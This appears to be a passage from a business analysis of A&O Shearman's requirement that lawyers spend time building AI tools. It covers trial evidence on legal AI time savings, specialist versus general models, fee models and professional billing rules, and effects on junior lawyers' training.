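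LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools cut the time on five of the six tasks, by 12% to 37%, and raised the quality of the work on four. Quality didn't improve on the non-disclosure agreement, the only task that came from deal work rather than disputes. One short agreement is weak evidence, but A&O Shearman's finance practices shouldn't assume that results from litigation tasks apply to them.

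The published article also gives productivity gains of 50% to 130%, which are easy to mistake for time saved. A student who takes 37% less time completes 59% more tasks per hour, and the larger gains presumably also reflect better marks. The time figures are the right ones for planning lawyers' hours.

A 2026 trial comes closer to what A&O Shearman wants from its practices, because legal experts wrote the tests the tool applies. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with judges and court lawyers in Los Angeles on debt cases that the defendant hasn't answered. Before ordering payment, the court must check several requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. The tool gives a recommendation on each of seven requirements and quotes the passages it relies on.

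Sixty-six law students reviewed real cases, some with the tool and some without. Students who had it spent 26% less time on the average requirement and were 6% more accurate. They saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case.

Participants in the trial gained most when they had to search many pages for an answer. Checking the date of the last payment took 34% less time, with 47% fewer errors. Tracing who had owned the debt required more reasoning, and the differences there weren't statistically significant. Reviewing a loan agreement involves both kinds of work, but the trial gives more support for a tool that finds the consent clause than for one that interprets an unusual clause.

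Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, though they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The time savings were calculated after counting the time students spent checking, which A&O Shearman apparently left out when it compared minutes with hours for its Harvey agents.

The kind of help a tool gives matters too. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. A practice could therefore choose a sensible task and still save no time if it built a summariser for it.

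The 30% saving that Microsoft and Harvey report for ContractMatrix is within the range of these results, so it is believable. But the trials don't verify it, because none of them used ContractMatrix or long negotiated contracts.

### From students to practising lawyers

There is little evidence on practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues mention a test, involving four lawyers, of a custom tool for checking dataset licences. The test found substantial time savings but did not measure changes in accuracy.

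Students may gain more than experienced lawyers would. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that *AI-Powered Lawyering* found Vincent mainly increased speed, especially for lower-skilled students. A senior finance lawyer who already knows where to look in a loan agreement has less time to save. But o1-preview is more than two years old and far behind current models, so the same trial today could produce larger savings. It is unclear which effect is bigger.

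Working faster could also leave lawyers with a weaker understanding of their work, which would be a problem because they must answer for the result. Another 2026 trial is somewhat reassuring. Four Minnesota law professors tested about 100 second- and third-year students, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The students combined legal materials, applied the rules and revised their analysis. Those who used AI early performed better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* But the trial didn't follow anyone through years of practice.

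A timed exercise also leaves out much of a lawyer's week, such as waiting for the other side, negotiating, and explaining things to clients. If drafting takes a third of the work on a deal and AI cuts drafting time by 30%, the whole deal takes 10% less of the lawyer's time. Even that saving may not raise the firm's profit, which depends on whether the firm or the client keeps it and whether the lawyer finds other paid work.

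### Legal products against general models

The case for building tools depends on how much more time a practice's own tool saves than a general assistant does, because a firm can buy one of those without giving up 3% of its lawyers' time.

Suppose the practice of 100 lawyers, with 180,000 billable hours a year and 5,400 hours spent on building, makes a tool that cuts the time for certain work by 25%. To recover one year's building hours, the practice must use the tool on work that would otherwise take 21,600 hours, or 12% of its total. But nearly all the firm's lawyers already use AI. If a general assistant would have cut the time for the same work by 20%, the new tool adds only five percentage points. The practice would then have to use it on work that would take 108,000 hours without AI, or 60% of its total.

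*AI-Powered Lawyering* is the best available comparison of a legal product with a general model. One of the researchers' aims, according to their AEA RCT Registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, was to study "domain-specific scaffolding", the legal sources, instructions and software that a company adds to a model. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products but no money.

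| Result | Vincent AI (legal product) | o1-preview (general model) |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 14%–37% | 12%–28% |
| Improvement in quality, on four of six tasks | 8%–15% | 10%–28% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts or cases) | 3 | 11 |

The general model, o1-preview, produced better work, including deeper legal analysis on three tasks, but the legal product, Vincent, was more reliable. In the 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the work of students using Vincent contained roughly as many hallucinations as the work of students without AI. A law firm might reasonably prefer the more reliable tool, since one invented case can embarrass it in court. But the two tools used different underlying technology, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the features added for legal work.

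Other legal products have been less reliable, even with a library of sources to draw on. In a separate evaluation, Lexis+ AI, a research tool from a major legal publisher, hallucinated 17% of the time, according to AI World (2026).

A general tool can give poor answers even when it has the right documents. Experienced public defenders gave NotebookLM, a general Google tool, a small set of relevant briefs and put 100 queries to it. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the answers, including failures to deal with nuanced legal contexts. This supports A&O Shearman's view that somebody has to give a tool more than a folder of precedents. But the test was exploratory, and the defenders didn't try a specialist tool on the same queries.

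General models still have trouble with long legal tasks. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran a benchmark, designed by Harvey, of complex work in several steps. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Harvey has a commercial interest in showing that general models need help, and Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, which publishes other legal benchmarks. A full pass is also a demanding standard, and a draft that misses one point can still save a lawyer hours.

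Lawyer-built tools could still do better, but the result doesn't show that they would, or which areas of law need them most. One benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined gave relatively high scores for patent and tax work, while another ranked commercial leases above intellectual property licensing. The researchers concluded that the ranking depends on the tasks chosen within each practice. A practice should therefore test AI on its own tasks before deciding what to build.

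Vals also compared legal products with lawyers in a 2025 report. Harvey's assistant matched or beat the lawyers on five of the six tasks it attempted, according to Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype*. The lawyers beat every tool at marking up contracts and searching American company filings. Harvey's assistant is the kind of broad legal tool that A&O Shearman's practices are supposed to improve on, so a test of the firm's claim would compare a leveraged finance tool with Harvey on the same loan agreements.

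In the Los Angeles trial, experts supplied the tool's legal tests. Students in both groups worked from the same checklist of requirements, so the trial measured what AI added to the experts' checklist. A&O Shearman still needs to know how much its lawyers' knowledge adds to AI.

Specialist tools may compete better on ease of checking than on intelligence. In a survey described in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 35% chose easier checking as the most important factor in increasing their use of AI, and 21% chose greater accuracy. A finance lawyer knows which clause a colleague will want to see before trusting an answer, and can design the tool to show it.

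### What survives a new model

Wakeling has said that constantly chasing the latest model is a mistake, which fits A&O Shearman's view that its tools are valuable because of the expertise its lawyers put into them. Lawyers who switched products every few months would also spend much of their time learning new software.

The opposing argument is that each new general model may overtake a tool built around an older one. The American law firm Cleary Gottlieb warns in *Thoughts on Managing the AI Transformation* that a tool introduced six months ago may already have fallen behind. *AI-Powered Lawyering* raises a related doubt about Vincent's ready-made prompts, because models were getting better at inferring context without them. AI developers are also moving into legal work directly. Anthropic's Claude for Legal includes plugins, or ready-made additions for legal tasks, according to Christian's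 *Several items re*.

Whether a tool saves at least as much time as was spent on it depends heavily on how long it stays better than the alternatives. The table extends the example of the practice that spends 5,400 hours on a tool. It leaves out upkeep, better quality and any new clients.

| How long the tool stays ahead | Share of the practice's work needed, compared with no AI | Share needed, compared with a general tool that saves 20% |
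|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24% | 120% (impossible) |
| 1 year | 12% | 60% |
| 3 years | 4% | 20% |

A new model can make parts of a tool obsolete, but not all of it. The Los Angeles tool ran on GPT-4.1, which was already old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Its developers had split the case files into pages, stored them in a searchable database and set the tool to retrieve four or ten pages for each question. They also wrote and refined separate instructions for each step. A newer model might read the whole file, which averaged 55 pages, and need little of this setup.

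The legal requirements would stay the same, as would the 188 cases the team had checked by hand, which it could use to find out quickly whether a new model was better. Three research assistants reviewed each case independently because even trained reviewers sometimes disagreed. Each review took 14 minutes on average, or about 130 hours in total, which is less than 3% of the time a 100-lawyer practice must spend building tools each year. Lawyers would cost more than students, and loan agreements take longer to read, but a good set of checked examples still looks affordable.

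For the loan-agreement tool, the parts would probably age as follows.

| Part of the tool | When the model changes | What else can make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tests | Keep | New laws or market terms |
| Checked examples | Keep, and use to test the new model | New types of agreement |
| Precedents | Keep | Changes in what lenders accept |
| Client data | Keep, if the client's consent covers the new model | The client's own changes |
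| Instructions to the model | Retest, then shorten or rewrite | Changes to the legal tests |
| Software that works around the model's weaknesses | Often discard | Changes in other software |

Putting legal tests into software can create problems. Worledge and colleagues worry that technology could make it harder for courts to change how they apply the law. Several Los Angeles judges were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which would require changing the tool as well as retraining people. If the lawyers in a practice have moved on to their next project, they might not notice that a tool still uses an old reading.

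Even a part that survives may stop being useful. A new model's training data may already cover the rules in a published statute, so a practice gains little by writing them out. The data is much less likely to include the terms a particular group of lenders accepted last month, because those deals are private. By this reasoning, a leveraged finance practice whose clients allow the use of their documents has more to put into a tool than a practice that relies mainly on public rules.

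The firm's bonus scheme doesn't quite fit this pattern. It gives credit for reusable prompts, the part of a tool most likely to need replacing, as well as for precedents, which last longer. Giving credit for checked examples would encourage lawyers to do the duller work that remains useful after the model changes.

Checked examples would also let a practice test the firm's central claim. In October 2025 Vals put the same 200 research questions to three legal products, to ChatGPT and to experienced lawyers. A finance practice could run a similar test on 50 old loan agreements, comparing its own tool with Harvey and the newest general model. It could then repeat the test after giving the general model the practice's legal tests and precedents. If the general model then did as well as the practice's own tool, the practice could keep those materials and stop maintaining the tool.

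## What fee data, client surveys and billing rules show

A&O Shearman's lawyers are spending time they could bill to clients on building tools meant to reduce billable hours. Whether the firm profits from this depends as much on how it charges as on how good the tools are. Most of its fees still come from hourly billing, so when a tool saves time, the client keeps the whole saving unless the firm raises its rates.

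### One job under two kinds of fee

Suppose a bank asks the leveraged finance practice to review a set of loan agreements. The job takes 100 hours at $800 an hour, so the bill is $80,000. The bank could instead agree to a fixed fee of $80,000. If each hour costs the firm $500, its profit is $30,000 either way.

The practice then builds a tool that cuts the job to 60 hours, a slightly bigger saving than researchers have measured in trials. The hourly bill falls to $48,000, while the fixed fee stays at $80,000 until the bank asks for a lower one.

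The firm's profit also depends on what happens to the 40 hours the tool frees. If no client buys them, they still cost $20,000 in salaries and rent. If another client buys them at $800 each, they bring in $32,000. Over time, the firm could employ fewer lawyers and save the $20,000. The table shows the profit in each case, including one where the bank negotiates the fixed fee down to $60,000.

| What happens to the 40 hours | Hourly billing | Fixed fee of $80,000 | Fixed fee of $60,000 |
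|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys them | –$2,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| The firm employs fewer people | $18,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Other clients buy them | $30,000 | $62,000 | $42,000 |

Under hourly billing, the firm can at best get back to the $30,000 it made without the tool. A fixed fee protects it from a loss but doesn't raise its profit if the freed lawyers sit idle.

The practice also has to recover the value of the time it must spend building tools. For 100 lawyers, that is 5,400 hours a year, worth $4.32m at $800 an hour if clients would have bought them all. When other clients buy the hours the tools free up, each job at the full fixed fee adds $32,000 of profit, so the practice needs 135 jobs to cover a year's building time. Once the fee drops to $60,000, each job adds only $12,000 and the practice needs 360. Under hourly billing at the old rate, it can't recover the $4.32m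 however many jobs it does.

The firm could offset this by raising its hourly rate. At $1,000 an hour, the bank would pay $60,000 for the 60-hour job, and the two sides would share the saving while keeping hourly billing. Keeping the bill at $80,000 would require a rate of $1,333, which few clients would accept for work that software now partly does.

More work from the same client would also help. At $48,000 a job, the bank would have to send two-thirds more jobs to keep the firm's fees level. That could happen with document reviews, because a bank that used to check a sample of its loans might decide to check all of them. It seems less likely with mergers, because cheaper legal work doesn't lead companies to merge.

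The fixed fee looks best in the table, but the client decides how long it stays at $80,000. LawFuel expects clients to tolerate the firm's wider margins until they learn how little time the work took. A large bank that regularly asks several firms for quotes could learn this at its next tender.

### The firm's own mix of fees

According to LawFuel, A&O Shearman's fixed-fee income has risen 15% in two years (about 7% a year), partly thanks to AI, but the firm still bills most of its fees by the hour. The firm hasn't published the share of its revenue that comes from fixed fees, so it is hard to judge how significant the growth is.

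The table shows what 15% growth would mean for three invented starting shares, assuming total revenue stayed at $3.7bn.

| Fixed fees two years ago | Fixed fees now | Extra fixed-fee income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue | 11.5% | $56m |
| 20% | 23% | $111m |
| 40% | 46% | $222m |

Fixed fees can't have started much above 43% of revenue, or they would now bring in more than half. In the middle case, with total revenue flat and fixed fees growing at the same pace, they would take another 11 years to reach half. The firm would then still bill mainly by the hour for most of the useful life of the tools built under the five-year plan.

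It's also unclear what the 15% is measured from. The merger took effect about two and a half years before the announcement, so the starting figure could cover Allen & Overy alone. In that case, fixed-fee income would have grown much more slowly than revenue, which was 37% higher in the merged firm's latest year than in Allen & Overy's final year, and the share of fixed fees would have fallen. It seems more likely that the starting figure combines the income of both old firms.

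Higher prices probably explain some of the increase. If the firm raised its fixed fees by 5% a year, that would account for about 10 of the 15 percentage points. "Partly thanks to AI" might mean that AI made fixed-price work cheaper to deliver, so partners offered it more often, or that clients bought new AI-based services at a set price.

The most useful figure would be the fee earned per hour on fixed-fee work. In the loan-review example, it rises from $800 to $1,333 once lawyers use the tool. Firms usually have lawyers record their time even on fixed-fee jobs, so A&O Shearman can presumably calculate this figure for each practice. If it didn't rise after a year of building, the practice would have reason to doubt its tool, or at least its prices.

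Wakeling wants to discuss "the economics" with clients earlier, and also told Harris-Davison that the firm's approach to designing AI is "open and transparent". That openness makes it hard for the firm to keep the whole saving for long, because a bank that has helped to design and test the loan-review tool knows that the job takes 60 hours and won't keep paying for 100.

That gives the firm a reason to settle the price before it builds anything. If the firm and the bank split the $32,000 difference between the old and new bills, the fixed fee would be $64,000. The practice would then need 270 jobs to recover a year's building time, twice as many as at the full fee, but it could plan on the price lasting for an agreed period. The bank would save $16,000 on each job and would have less reason to look for another firm.

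### What clients want from the savings

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi told their law firms that bills should fall as AI takes over routine work, according to *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software and research, found that clients began writing explicit AI discounts into their tenders in 2026.

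Banks like these are the natural customers for a leveraged finance or loan-transfer tool. Their large legal departments can also compare bills from many firms. But a general request for smaller invoices is only an opening position and doesn't show what discount the banks obtained.

Other clients are less demanding. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report*, about two-thirds of corporate respondents thought outside law firms should use AI, but fewer than 20% required it in their guidelines or tenders, according to *AI and the billable hour*. A client that hasn't asked its law firm to use AI is unlikely to have worked out how much AI should reduce its bill. This may be why firms have kept some of the savings so far.

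That seems to be changing. Thomson Reuters' analysis of the 2026 Legalweek conference, also described in *AI and the billable hour*, found clients asking for more detailed bills and proof of measurable savings on particular matters. Some wanted firms to use AI and finish sooner, but then resisted paying for work they believed AI had produced too cheaply. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to both law firms and legal departments, so it benefits when each side thinks the other expects it to use them.

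Proving a saving on one matter is hard because no two loan portfolios are alike and the firm can't do the same review twice, once with the tool and once without. It could show the bank its average hours on similar jobs before and after the tool arrived. Those averages would also help clients negotiate the next fixed fee. A client that has agreed to a fixed fee may never see the hours, so the move away from hourly billing makes the demand for proof harder to meet.

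The headline of Legal Futures' *Lawyers “need to find new ways to charge” in AI world* sums up the view of costs lawyers, who specialise in legal bills, although their representative pointed out that many lawyers already use alternatives to the billable hour. Costs lawyers help firms work out those alternatives, so they would gain business if more firms adopted them.

### Work that clients do themselves

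Clients can also keep the saving by doing the work in-house. In October 2026 HSBC, which has law firms among its customers, published its yearly survey of 100 UK law firms. Almost three-quarters named greater use of technology in legal work as a cause of disruption, and 60% named clients taking more work in-house (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI*).

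These are law firms' opinions about their clients, and they don't measure how much work the firms have lost. A firm might name in-house work as a cause of disruption whether it has lost one contract or a tenth of its revenue. The sample also covers UK firms in general, few of which resemble A&O Shearman. But firms have no obvious reason to exaggerate how well their clients manage without them.

Clients' use of AI can also create work for outside lawyers. Helen Drayton, chief executive of the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, described clients who arrive at meetings with AI-generated strategies that the lawyer must spend time advising against. She asked how a firm should charge for that time. Under hourly billing, the firm simply bills for it, though the charge is awkward to explain to the client. Five extra hours on the loan review would add $4,000 to the bill. Under a fixed fee, they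 would add $2,500 to the firm's costs and nothing to the bill, so a firm that moves to fixed fees has to define carefully what the price includes.

David Beech, chief executive of the listed law firm Knights, said companies' top lawyers may be using AI tools that their own law firms recommended or developed. A&O Shearman licenses ContractMatrix to clients, so it could lose fees when they use it for work they would otherwise pay the firm to do.

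Suppose the bank pays $100,000 a year for such a licence and two-thirds of that is profit. The firm makes $30,000 on each loan review it does by the hour. If the licence leads the bank to do two reviews a year itself, the firm gains slightly, provided its lawyers find other work. At three reviews, it loses money. The licence could still be worth selling, since the bank might otherwise buy a competitor's tool and do the reviews itself.

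Clients will probably start by keeping the simplest work in-house, while still sending difficult or risky work to outside firms. That would leave A&O Shearman with matters on which it can charge high rates but its tools save the least time. A practice choosing what to build could ask which work its clients will still send out in three years.

### Falcon and the flat fee

Wim Dejonghe, who was Allen & Overy's global managing partner from 2008 and its global senior partner from 2016 until the merger, is among those who argue that large firms can't resolve this tension. He has invested in Falcon, a law firm in Ghent and Brussels built around AI, which launched on 1 October 2026 with €1.5m of early funding. Trade publications have called him a co-founder, but Falcon's materials describe him as a founding adviser, according to LawFuel's *Ex-A&O Chief Wim Dejonghe Backs AI Law Firm Falcon* (2026).

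Peacock (2026) reports in *The death of the billable hour* that Falcon plans to charge a flat €1,000 a month to review six "high-friction" contracts. A new client starts with a 45-minute call. Lawyers check the work, and the client typically gets it back within 24 hours.

That comes to about €167 a contract, which would buy a little over 20 minutes of a lawyer's time at A&O Shearman's average fee. Falcon must either keep its lawyers' part in each review very short or pay them much less, and it probably has to do both. The price is also for ordinary commercial contracts, and reviewing a negotiated loan agreement would probably cost more.

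Falcon doesn't threaten A&O Shearman's revenue at this price. A thousand clients would bring Falcon €12m a year, well under 1% of what A&O Shearman earns. Falcon matters because it has a stronger incentive to keep improving its software. When the software saves a lawyer ten minutes, Falcon keeps the benefit, whereas an A&O Shearman practice that bills by the hour would charge the client for ten fewer minutes.

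Dejonghe said this tension was "very difficult to solve from inside a billable-hour model". He is an investor in the alternative, and Falcon had been open for only a few days when he said it, but he also spent 16 years leading Allen & Overy and knows how its partners think about fees. With the 3% requirement, A&O Shearman is attempting what he considers so difficult. The requirement makes practices build the tools even where hourly billing gives them little reason to, but it doesn't change how they charge for the work afterwards.

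Other new firms are taking a similar approach. Eudia, an AI company, has set up its own AI-assisted law firm to compete with firms that bill by the hour, according to Colliander.

### What the professional rules allow

Professional rules limit what lawyers can charge, even if a client would pay more. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest professional body for American lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. ABA opinions are guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules, usually based on the ABA's model rules.

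Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour and uses AI to draft a court document in 15 minutes may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the work would have taken without AI. In the loan-review example, the firm can bill only 60 hours, regardless of how much the tool cost to build.

The opinion is more controversial on fixed fees, where it says that charging the same flat fee as before "may be unreasonable" if AI makes a task much quicker. In *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?* (Thomson Reuters Institute, 2025), Josten objects that this measures the value of legal work by the time it takes. By that logic, he argues, a lawyer who wrote out a will by hand could justify a much larger fee than one who produced the same will with good software.

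Josten also thinks the opinion assumes that the client didn't expect the lawyer to use AI when they agreed the price. A client could accept a fixed fee, get a good result, and then demand money back because the work was quick. He proposes that firms state in their terms that they will use the most advanced technology they can competently handle, unless the client instructs otherwise.

Virginia's Supreme Court, by contrast, approved the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025) in November 2025. Under that opinion, charging the same fixed fee with AI as without it is not automatically unreasonable. Virginia's rule on fees lists eight factors, and the Bar said lawyers shouldn't treat time as the most important one. Skill is another factor, and the Bar reasoned that a job may require more of it when a lawyer has to direct the AI and catch its errors.

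The two opinions don't strictly contradict each other, since a fee that "may be" unreasonable isn't always unreasonable, but they leave lawyers in quite different positions. A Virginia lawyer who charges $80,000 for the 60-hour review can point to an approved opinion that lets lawyers keep some benefit from working faster. She must still explain the basis of the fee, especially if AI has greatly reduced her time. A lawyer relying on the ABA's guidance would be safer cutting the fee or getting the bank's informed agreement to the full amount.

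In England, where A&O Shearman has its headquarters, the rules focus more on telling clients what they will pay. *Information on costs*, a LexisNexis guidance note, says the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) rarely limits what firms can charge. The note also cites the Legal Ombudsman's principle that a bill should never surprise the client, and lists poor cost estimates among the most common causes of complaints. The Ombudsman mainly helps individuals and small organisations, so a large bank would have to rely on its contract or the courts.

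English law requires solicitors' charges for work outside the courts to be fair and reasonable. Time is one of several considerations, along with the difficulty of the work, the skill it needs and the value of what is at stake. This is closer to Virginia's approach than to the ABA's. The SRA's 2026 warning notice on AI dealt mainly with inaccuracy and confidentiality. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Solicitors Regulation Authority highlights concern over AI-generated inaccuracies and breaches of confidentiality*, the notice did not change professional standards, and individuals remain responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

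Sophisticated clients are unlikely to need these rules. A bank that knows about the tool can refuse to pay $80,000. The rules matter more to clients who don't know how long the work took and have no other quote for comparison.

### A court refuses an AI discount

On 30 October 2026, six days before A&O Shearman's announcement, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided a dispute about AI and legal fees in *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong*. The case began in Colorado, where Flux Drive, which makes equipment for industrial motors, sued several defendants over allegedly stolen trade secrets. The trial court dismissed the claims against an engineer, his wife and their partnership, all from Illinois, because it had no jurisdiction over them.

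A Colorado law requires the losing side to pay the defendants' legal fees after such a dismissal. The trial court awarded the defendants the full $114,663 they asked for, using the "lodestar" method, which multiplies a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable rate. A later award for further work brought the total to $183,000, according to Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight*.

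Flux Drive argued on appeal that the defendants' law firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, had charged for routine tasks and that the firm's use of AI should have reduced the bill. The defendants replied that lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research and that Flux Drive couldn't identify any inflated time entry.

All three judges sided with the defendants. According to Colliander, the judges accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, and therefore the fee. But lawyers have a professional duty to verify the cases they cite, and anyone who says a bill is inflated has to prove it. Flux Drive had offered no evidence that AI made the hours unreasonable.

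The ruling doesn't establish that law firms may keep the savings from AI. Brownstein had billed the hours its lawyers worked, and Flux Drive objected that the work should have taken fewer hours. Flux Drive was also the opponent, not the client. A bank unhappy with its own law firm's bill can refuse to pay it in full or take its next job elsewhere, without having to prove anything to a judge.

The burden of proof could become easier to meet as firms advertise their tools. Suppose A&O Shearman won a contract dispute and asked a court to order the other side to pay for 23 hours of contract review. The other side could quote Microsoft's claim that ContractMatrix saves seven hours on an average review, then ask whether the lawyers had used it. The claim might not apply to that contract, but it is more specific than anything Flux Drive had.

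Checking could also use up some of the saving. Michael Berman, a commentator on the case, linked it to the "verification-value paradox", researcher Joshua Yuvaraj's term for the way checking AI's work can cancel out the time it saves. Trials that counted checking time still found savings, so the effect isn't universal. It is probably strongest in court documents. In February the Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay the other side $1,000 for filing made-up cases from ChatGPT, and it has proposed requiring lawyers to certify that a human checked every citation, quotation and legal analysis.

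### Charging clients for building time

A lawyer billing by the hour can charge a client only for time spent on that client's work. Time spent building a loan tool for the whole practice doesn't qualify, even if the client later benefits from it. That time is a general cost of the firm, like training or rent, and clients pay for it indirectly through rates and fixed prices.

Similarly, under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer generally can't charge a client for learning to use an AI tool that she will use regularly for other clients, because keeping up with technology is part of being competent. If the client asks her to use a particular tool she doesn't know, she may be able to charge for learning it. The opinion recommends agreeing on this beforehand, preferably in writing.

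The same reasoning supports charging for a tool that a client commissions. If the bank asks the practice to build a loan-review tool for its own portfolio and agrees to pay for 200 hours, those hours are ordinary billable work, which would come to $160,000 at $800 an hour. Under an older ABA opinion, 93-379, the firm can't then charge a second bank for the same hours, even if the second bank gets the same benefit. The first bank may also want part of the income if the firm sells the tool to others.

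Formal Opinion 512 lets a firm charge clients for using an unusual tool it has invested heavily in building, if the tool makes its work faster or better and the client agrees to the charge in advance. Without that agreement, the firm can pass on no more than the tool's direct cost and a reasonable share of related expenses.

A usage charge would solve part of the problem with hourly billing. Suppose the bank pays for 60 hours at $800 and another $8,000 for using the tool. Its bill is $56,000, 30% less than before. If other clients buy the 40 freed hours, the practice makes $8,000 more than it did without the tool, and 540 such jobs would recover the cost of a year's building time. That is a lot of loan reviews for one practice, but clients of other practices might also pay to use the tool.

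The bank would have to accept the charge, and it might reasonably ask why it should pay extra for software when its lawyers' rates already cover their other equipment. Harvey's general assistant also limits how much the practice could charge. If that assistant could cut the same job to 65 hours, the bank would pay $52,000 with no usage charge, and the practice's own tool would be more expensive.

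## What staffing and training data suggest about lawyers' roles

A practice can charge for its own tool only if the tool works better than a general assistant, and that depends partly on who builds it. The 3% requirement sets how much time lawyers spend building tools, but not which lawyers build each one. A newly qualified associate could instruct a tool to find every transfer clause in a loan agreement without knowing which ones would worry a bank. A partner would know, but clients pay the most for a partner's time.

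### Who does which part of the building

A&O Shearman describes Vantage as "designed and tested by lawyers", who work with MIG's developers and technologists. When the firm announced its Harvey agents, Wakeling spoke of putting its lawyers' "brains in our tech stack". Neither statement covers how partners and associates divide the work, so the division below is an inference from what the work involves.

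For the loan-agreement tool, a partner would decide what counts as a good answer. She might want a warning whenever a borrower can move assets out of the lenders' reach, or only when the assets are worth more than a certain amount. A senior associate would write tests based on that decision and settle most of the doubtful cases. Junior associates would draft the instructions, run them on old agreements and record the errors. Developers would turn the result into software that colleagues can use.

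The table prices the lawyers' part of one such project. The hours and rates are invented, and clients would otherwise have bought every hour.

| Group | Hours | Hourly rate | Fees given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 20 | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Senior associate | 100 | $900 | $90,000 |
| Junior associates | 280 | $600 | $168,000 |
| All lawyers | 400 | $720 (average) | $288,000 |

The partner costs the most per hour but accounts for only about a tenth of the total. If she gave no time and the juniors misunderstood what lenders care about, the practice could waste the $168,000 of the juniors' time. The most valuable builders are therefore the most expensive to take off client work, but a practice needs few of their hours.

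The firm can also use those hours carefully by having a partner read only the agreements that associates mark differently. If two associates separately mark the same 50 agreements and disagree about 15, the partner can read just those 15, which takes five hours at 20 minutes each.

A partner's availability may be a bigger constraint than the cost of her time. A colleague can usually take over a junior's document review, but a client who hired a particular partner to negotiate a loan expects that partner to do it. If the negotiation lasts six weeks, the juniors building an AI tool have to wait for her decisions or guess what she would decide.

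*City law firm Shoosmiths launches Microsoft-led AI tool for junior lawyers* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that lawyers for Andrew Gerrie, the former chief executive of Lush, raised their fees before a June 2026 trial in a dispute involving the cosmetics company, partly because they needed senior lawyers to train an AI model. A&O Shearman can't normally bill a client like this for a tool that serves a whole practice.

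### Building and promotion

In the year to April 2026, the firm promoted 33 lawyers to partner and hired 24 more from outside, according to A&O Shearman. Global Legal Post reported that M&A and finance dominated the promotions. About 3,300 of the firm's lawyers are not partners, so roughly one in a hundred was promoted. The odds are better for senior associates, but partnerships are scarce enough that a year away from clients could affect their chances.

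The firm considers AI work in bonuses and reviews. The published terms of the 3% requirement don't cover promotion, which is decided separately, so the effect of AI work on an associate's chances has to be guessed from how partnerships usually choose partners.

A candidate for partnership generally has to show that she can bring in work. An associate who spends a year building AI tools full time misses that year's deals, and the in-house lawyer at a client bank who used to call her gets into the habit of calling someone else. She might do better building the tool with the bank, because she could then spend more time with its legal department than she would have as the third most senior lawyer on a deal.

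Some lawyers who build AI tools have done well. Francesca Bennetts, who studied theology, is a partner in MIG. She describes her work in Legal Cheek's *AI, innovation and life as a 'hybrid lawyer'*, an article produced with the firm. James Phoenix was a litigator and investigations specialist for ten years before moving into AI, according to his profile at Linklaters, another magic circle firm. He used AI to write a prototype Excel add-in, spent six months on an internal AI secondment in 2025, and is now an R&D AI Lead who also advises clients.

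Both firms had reason to publicise these careers, and both people became specialists. A finance associate who wants to build tools for a year and then return to finance is in a different position, though a six-month secondment like Phoenix's would at least shorten her absence.

Assigning credit is another problem when a whole practice uses a tool. The partner who decided what counted as a good answer may present the tool in public, while only the developer knows which associate wrote most of the tests. Lawyers applying for promotion can list the deals they worked on, and the firm could also let them list the tools they helped build. It could check those claims against the software's version history, which normally records who changed what. A lawyer who spends 40 hours repairing a colleague's old tool would still find it harder to impress a promotion committee than one who launched a new tool.

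### What junior lawyers might stop learning

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned in November 2026 that AI could leave junior lawyers less skilled. He argued that their mundane tasks are "part of the process by which lawyers learn". A junior reads 50 cases and gradually sees which ones matter, or drafts a note and learns from a senior colleague's criticism. According to Legal Futures' *Sales* (2026), he thought a firm that eliminated this work might raise its productivity this year but fail to develop its people for the next ten.

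The warning applies to A&O Shearman, which makes a qualified lawyer responsible for all advice. The lawyers checking its tools in ten years will be today's juniors. *If AI does the junior work* (Ng, 2026), by a partner at the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, raises the same concern about Australian firms.

*City law firms ‘sleepwalking into a crisis’ over AI overreliance* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reported that the consultancy Positive Group made a similar argument about City of London firms in June 2026. Positive Group found that firms were adding AI to their old ways of working, and that lawyers short of time were accepting AI answers without examining them properly. It partly blamed the pressure of billable hours. It also said that automating document review and basic research was dismantling the apprenticeship through which juniors had learned.

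Positive Group's data showed that more than 60% of lawyers use AI for everyday tasks such as drafting and research. That figure doesn't measure how often they fail to check its output. Ward-Brennan also mentions law firms that submitted false material to courts, including a case at Pinsent Masons in which a junior lawyer was blamed. These cases are serious, but a handful can't show that junior lawyers in general are losing skills.

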